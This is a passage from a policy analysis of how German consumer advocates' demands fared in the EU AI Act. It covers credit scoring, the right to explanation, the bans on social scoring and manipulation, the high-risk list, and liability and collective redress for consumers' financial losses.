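In September, however, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung revealed that SCHUFA also uses other models, including a separate score for mortgages. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), SCHUFA rejected the charge that it lacks transparency, and companies can get additional credit data on request. Special scores are not new, as Blasek's slides list different values for the same person at banks, mail-order companies and shops. People could see these values only if they paid. Special scores limit what the new openness achieves,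 because someone could check the published score, find it correct and still not know the score that led a lender to refuse them a mortgage.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

vzbv complained in 2021 that the Commission's draft of the AI Act offered consumers little beyond labels on a few kinds of system. The adopted act adds a right to an explanation in Article 86. It applies when an organisation makes a decision on the basis of output from certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A clerk's involvement does not remove the right, so Article 86 avoids the problem Müller saw in the GDPR.

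Article 86 still gives people less than vzbv wanted. The organisation using the system, such as a bank, must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but the article does not expressly require it to disclose weights or accuracy figures. The organisation may also lack details of how the system works, and it does not have to review the decision. A very simple score might not count as AI if it only applies rules that people wrote.

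### The ban on social scoring

vzbv did not want to abolish credit scoring, which it considered useful for narrow purposes under strict rules. In 2021 it called for a ban on social scoring by private companies, meaning systems that rate people's trustworthiness from their social behaviour or predicted personality. Its example was an Airbnb patent for using social media and other online data to predict whether a guest can be trusted. A lender that looks at unpaid debts is using financial behaviour to make a financial decision. Airbnb's method would let remarks made in one part of life count against a person in another.

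The Commission's draft banned social scoring only by or for public authorities. Article 5 of the adopted act also covers companies, so vzbv largely got what it wanted. The article forbids AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. vzbv had considered both conditions appropriate.

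Ordinary credit scoring remains legal. A lender that lowered people's scores because of their friends or posts would come much closer to breaking the ban, and the Consumer Credit Directive separately bars the use of social networks as a source for credit checks. The word "unrelated" leaves room for dispute, since a holiday platform could argue that a guest's online behaviour is relevant to how they will treat a flat.

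### Rights that few people use

After Müller had left, vzbv's *KI-Verordnung* (2024) warned that most consumers would rarely use their new rights to complain and to get an explanation. Most do not know that these rights exist, what the AI Act requires of companies or what a proper explanation should contain, and often they can't tell that a company is using a relevant AI system. Making a request also takes more time and effort than most people can spare. vzbv wanted the supervisory authority to help people word their requests, in person if necessary.

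The two European cases support the warning. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to the data protection authority in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the CJEU's ruling. The Austrian customer, whose dispute was over a phone contract worth 10 euros a month, won in court in 2019 but was still trying to get a proper explanation when the CJEU ruled in 2025.

vzbv's own 2021 proposal would have left part of this problem in place, because it required companies to explain a decision only when the consumer asked. A package leaflet comes in the box. If a bank had to send Müller's version with every refusal, applicants would get at least a partial explanation without having to know that they were entitled to one.

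## Economic harm in the AI Act and compensation for consumers

An explanation may show a customer that a system cost her money, but it doesn't compensate her. vzbv and the European Commission also disagreed about how far the AI Act should treat such a loss as harm.

In a statement for vzbv, Müller welcomed the Commission's April 2021 plan to regulate AI but called its approach "too weak and not ambitious enough". He said it concentrated on a few high-risk systems and neglected economic damage. His example was a system that uses opaque personality analysis to shut people out of services or whole markets. He also objected that the draft banned manipulation only to protect children, older people and people with disabilities, although a company can pressure anyone into an overpriced purchase. This objection was slightly overstated, because the draft's ban on subliminal techniques covered everyone.

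vzbv developed the objection in its position paper of August 2021. The draft dealt with risks to safety, health and fundamental rights, and so mostly with people as citizens, patients, employees and students. It neglected financial losses and breaches of consumer rights. Credit scoring was the only typical consumer market on the high-risk list.

The two kinds of harm overlap more than vzbv suggested. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes consumer protection, and the act's recitals mention it among the rights at stake. But the Charter only commits EU policy to a high level of consumer protection, which is much vaguer than a right not to face discrimination. A customer who pays 15 euros too much would therefore struggle to show that anyone had violated her fundamental rights.

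### The uses vzbv wanted on the high-risk list

vzbv asked legislators to add AI systems for:

- insurance, including premiums, risk categories and claims
- automated investment for consumers
- payment services and debt collection
- scores and profiles that determine access to services or markets
- access to housing, such as the selection of tenants
- access to social security

vzbv saw insurance as the clearest case of economic harm. Some car insurers measure how a customer drives and adjust the premium, and Generali's Vitality programme rewards life insurance customers for healthy behaviour. vzbv feared that such bonuses would attract people who were already healthy and price others out of the market. The government's consumer advisory council had quoted an insurer's warning that some customers could exploit these tariffs at the expense of people whose illnesses have nothing to do with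 lifestyle.

The argument is stronger for health than for cars, because a driver who brakes too hard can learn to drive better, and a higher premium may encourage that, but someone with an inherited illness can't earn the bonus by trying harder. Private insurers have always charged more for higher risks, and vzbv did not say how much of this it would accept.

The insurance start-up Lemonade asked customers to submit claims on video and used AI to check the videos for non-verbal signs of fraud. An honest customer who looks nervous on camera could lose a payout this way. After criticism, the company said it used face recognition only to stop one person from making multiple claims.

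The payment case came from complaints during the pandemic's boom in online shopping. A large payment provider rejected customers' transfers, allegedly because the payment reference did not exactly match its specifications. It then brought in a debt collection agency and charged the customers the extra cost. vzbv pointed out that the provider must have known whose money it was, since it notified those customers of the rejection.

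The customers had good reason to complain, but vzbv only presumed that the process was fully automatic, and a program can compare two pieces of text without AI. Putting such processes on the high-risk list might therefore not have helped them.

Annex III of the adopted act, which lists the high-risk uses, includes only a small part of what vzbv wanted to add. It covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. DAV's *AI Act im aktuariellen Kontext* (2025), a paper by German actuaries, quotes this passage. Car, liability and household insurance are not on the list, nor are automated investment, payments and debt collection. Tools for selecting tenants are covered only if they assess creditworthiness. Public benefits are listed, but they were already in the Commission's draft.

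vzbv also failed to change how the list can grow. The draft let the Commission add uses only within the eight areas already listed, and only because of risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. vzbv wanted to remove the first limit and add economic harm to the second. The adopted act keeps both limits, so the Commission probably could not add personalised prices in online shops, however much they cost consumers.

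### The ban on manipulation

The draft AI Act banned two kinds of manipulation: subliminal techniques, and systems that exploit weaknesses due to age or disability. Both bans applied only if a company used the system "in order to" distort someone's behaviour and the likely harm was physical or psychological. vzbv expected the bans to fail because intent is almost impossible to prove and hardly any company will admit it.

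The limit on the type of harm excluded financial loss, the most common kind of damage. A video game can time its offers for when a particular player tends to buy, and the player can lose money without suffering any psychological harm. German players spent almost 1.8 billion euros on in-game purchases in 2018, according to vzbv, though this includes purchases that people were happy with. vzbv also wanted the law to protect anyone in temporary distress, since grief, exhaustion or pain can make any adult easier to exploit.

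Human salespeople can also exploit grief, but the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) argued that AI lets a company do this to many customers at once, using detailed data about each of them. Its evidence that customers were worse off as a result was weak. The Canadian car insurance company Kanetix used AI to target undecided customers and raised its conversion rate by 13 percent, but some of those customers may have welcomed the offer.

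The adopted Article 5 addresses much of this criticism. The ban can now apply to a system that has the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not the objective. The harm must be "significant", but it no longer has to be physical or psychological, and the recitals mention financial interests and harm that accumulates over time. The ban on exploiting weaknesses also covers a person's social or economic situation, so it could protect someone deep in debt.

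However, it does not mention grief or exhaustion. The recitals also allow ordinary, lawful advertising, and a court may well decide that a loss of 15 euros is not significant.

vzbv also wanted to stop companies from reading customers' emotions or identifying people in public places. It feared that a car dealer could use signs of a customer's emotional state to get a higher price, and that smart glasses could identify strangers. It would have allowed emotion recognition for purposes that clearly benefit consumers, such as monitoring patients. The adopted act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, so a shop may still use it if it informs customers and the system meets the high-risk rules. The ban on live face recognition in public applies only to law enforcement, and has exceptions. Companies may not build face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet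 or security cameras, and they remain subject to data protection law.

### The delay until December 2027

The original bans have applied since February 2025, but the Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. This amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties for the uses in Annex III, which include credit assessment according to National Law Review, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the lack of finished technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026.

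The amendment also added two bans, neither of which deals with financial loss. They cover AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and AI that generates material depicting child sexual abuse. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the opposite side to vzbv. She thinks the act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only gives the EU more time. The delay leaves people applying for life insurance without the new protections for 16 more months.

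### The business associations' objections

German insurers supported risk-based rules but thought existing law already protected their customers. GDV's *Positionspapier des Gesamtverbandes der Deutschen Versicherungswirtschaft zum Vorschlag der EU-Kommission*, from July 2021, points to the laws on insurance supervision, insurance sales, data protection, discrimination and unfair business practices. GDV wanted new rules only where evidence showed a gap, and warned that more bureaucracy could stifle innovations that benefit customers.

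Asking for evidence is reasonable, but insurers hold most of it. GDV also warned that giving supervisors direct interfaces to training and test data would create security risks, because attackers could use the data to manipulate the AI.

The insurers argued more convincingly that the draft covered harmless programs. A company's own job portal could count as high-risk even if it only notified people of vacancies matching their criteria. Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft (2023), which represents the German banking associations, also objected to sweeping classifications. The adopted act exempts listed systems that perform only minor tasks and pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people. An insurer could therefore hardly use the exemption for a model that sets premiums from personal data.

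The electrical industry won a less noticed change to the rule that providers of high-risk systems must analyse the risks those systems pose. The draft did not specify which kinds of risk. ZVEI (2021), the industry's association, wanted to limit the analysis to health, safety and fundamental rights. It argued that other risks, such as financial ones, were often irrelevant to the regulation's aims, but did not say whose finances it meant.

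The adopted Article 9 contains the same limit. The provider of a credit scoring system must consider whether the system discriminates against women, but not whether it makes loans slightly too expensive for everyone. Even if the high-risk list had included every use vzbv wanted, Article 9 would still not have covered much of the financial harm that concerned vzbv.

PKV-Verband (2025), the association of private health insurers, still considers the high-risk duties disproportionate and says that assessing an applicant's risk is fundamentally different from credit scoring. The calculations differ, but in both cases a wrong prediction can make an important contract more expensive.

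Some insurers may fall outside the act altogether because of the methods they use. GDV's *Positionspapier des Gesamtverbandes der Deutschen Versicherungswirtschaft zur Definition eines KI-Systems* welcomes the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not count linear and logistic regression as AI. Both are standard methods for predicting costs and risks, and SCHUFA has used logistic regression for credit scores. vzbv had praised the draft act's broad definition of AI because it included such systems.

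### Strict liability

A consumer who sues for damages usually has to prove that the other side was at fault. In its 2019 paper, vzbv argued that this is hardly possible with an ADM system, because the consumer can't see what happened inside it. It gave three examples of losses:

- A bank wrongly judges a customer to be a bad risk, and she has to take a more expensive loan elsewhere.
- A fault in a smart home's heating, watering or alarm system causes damage.
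- A comparison site gives the impression that it is showing the cheapest offer, and the customer pays more than necessary.

vzbv therefore proposed strict liability for relevant systems. The consumer would have to show that the system caused the damage while in its intended use. If the damage was typical of that kind of system, the operator would have to pay, however careful it had been.

vzbv took the liability of people who keep cars or animals as its model. Even a careful keeper can't rule out that a car will crash or a dog will bite, so the keeper is liable for these typical kinds of damage. vzbv argued that a self-learning system can likewise come to act in ways that people only partly control.

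The comparison works well for a care robot that injures a patient, but less well for a bank or a shop. German law makes animal keepers pay for death, injury and damage to property, but not for purely financial losses. It is also more lenient about working animals than pets, so a farmer whose cow causes an accident can avoid liability by proving that he took proper care of it. A bank that uses a scoring system in its business is more like the farmer than a pet owner.

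vzbv knew that it was going beyond physical harm. It argued that self-determination and freedom from total surveillance are important enough to justify strict liability. That is a good reason to compensate people for errors in face recognition, but it says little about an overpriced loan.

Credit scores, unlike dog bites, are supposed to lead to some refusals. If a bank had to pay for every loss its system caused, it would owe money even to applicants it was right to refuse. vzbv's example involves a mistaken assessment, but someone would still have to show that the assessment was wrong, which brings back much of the difficulty that strict liability was supposed to remove.

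The borrower would also have to prove that the mistake changed the bank's decision. If the bank would have refused her anyway because of her other debts, the wrong entry did not cause her loss. The owner of a smart home would have to show that the heating controller caused the flood and not an old pipe. Under strict liability, neither would have to prove that the programmers were careless, but causation may be harder to prove.

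vzbv also left unclear who would pay. It referred variously to operators, providers and users, who may be different companies. And it tied liability to intended use by the consumer, which fits a smart home but not a loan application, where only the bank uses the system.

vzbv thought that a score of someone's creditworthiness or trustworthiness could hurt them even if it was correct. It wanted compensation for such non-material damage, on the model of Article 82 of the GDPR. That article already covers damage from breaches of data protection law, and the company is liable unless it proves that it was not responsible. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that the damage need not be serious, but that the person must show they suffered some. They have no claim under Article 82 if the score is correct and the company calculated it lawfully.

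### Small losses spread over many people

In an invented example, a comparison site promises to show the cheapest offer but puts a more expensive one at the top, and 200,000 customers each pay 15 euros too much, a total of 3 million euros. Hardly anyone will sue over 15 euros, because they would have to advance court fees several times that amount and might lose. If 100 customers did sue and win, the site would owe them only 1,500 euros in damages.

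vzbv suggested collective lawsuits for such cases. In a representative action, a consumer organisation can bring one case for all the customers and spread the cost of lawyers and experts. Since October 2023, German law has allowed organisations to sue directly for payments to consumers. BVMed (2026), the association of medical technology companies, warns in a presentation that the law makes collective proceedings easier to bring.

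But customers still have to register. If one in ten does so in the hypothetical case, the site repays 300,000 euros and keeps the other 2.7 million. vzbv therefore also wanted to make it easier to skim off unlawful profits, which a court can do without finding every customer.

The site's profit may be smaller than its customers' loss. If the site earned 5 euros in extra commission from each sale and the sellers kept the other 10, skimming off the site's profit would bring in 1 million euros. The site would no longer gain by misleading people, but its customers would get nothing back, because under German competition law the money goes to the federal budget. The law also allows profits to be skimmed off only if the company acted with intent or gross negligence.

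vzbv cited its proceedings against Volkswagen as evidence for collective enforcement, which had led to a settlement of 830 million euros for German consumers in 2020. The case did not involve AI. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and made the exhaust look cleaner than it was on the road. American authorities had exposed the deception in 2015.

The case shows that many people can get money through a single procedure once the wrongdoing is known. With personalised prices, someone would first have to discover the wrongdoing. Customers may also have lost different amounts for different reasons, which makes their claims harder to handle together.

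In 2021 vzbv said that more than half of its legal actions ended out of court, with the company promising to stop the disputed practice. Such promises protect future customers at little expense, but they don't repay past ones.

### Compensation under current law

vzbv asked the EU to let consumer organisations enforce the AI Act under the Representative Actions Directive, and the adopted act does so in Article 110. But the AI Act gives consumers no claim to damages of its own. An organisation that wants money for them needs another legal basis, such as contract law, and it can't sue over high-risk duties that have not yet begun.

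The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) does more for people who suffer physical damage. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects, even without proof of fault. If the injured person makes a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

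This is close to vzbv's 2019 demand that product liability law cover damage from ADM systems and ease the burden of proof. It is narrower than vzbv's proposal for strict liability, under which the consumer would not have had to prove a defect.

Germany has to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), would be the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. The bill had its first reading on 4 March, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), and was still in parliament in June, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026).

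The rules are to cover products that companies place on the market from 9 December, according to PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026). A smart heating system bought in 2025 would therefore stay under the old law. DIHK, the umbrella body of the chambers of commerce, complained that the bill's burden-of-proof rules went further than the directive requires and would create disproportionate bureaucracy.

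The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy unless they come with one of these kinds of damage. The borrower with the more expensive loan and the customers of the comparison site therefore cannot claim compensation under it.

A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped some consumers. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. Consumers would usually still have had to prove the fault itself. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

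People with purely financial losses have to rely on other laws. The borrower may have a claim under the GDPR if the bank used wrong data about her. Since 2022, German competition law has let consumers claim damages for misleading business practices, so the comparison site's customers could sue if they can prove the site was at least negligent. But a customer who is overcharged because an insurer's model predicts badly will usually have no claim unless false data, discrimination or deception was involved.
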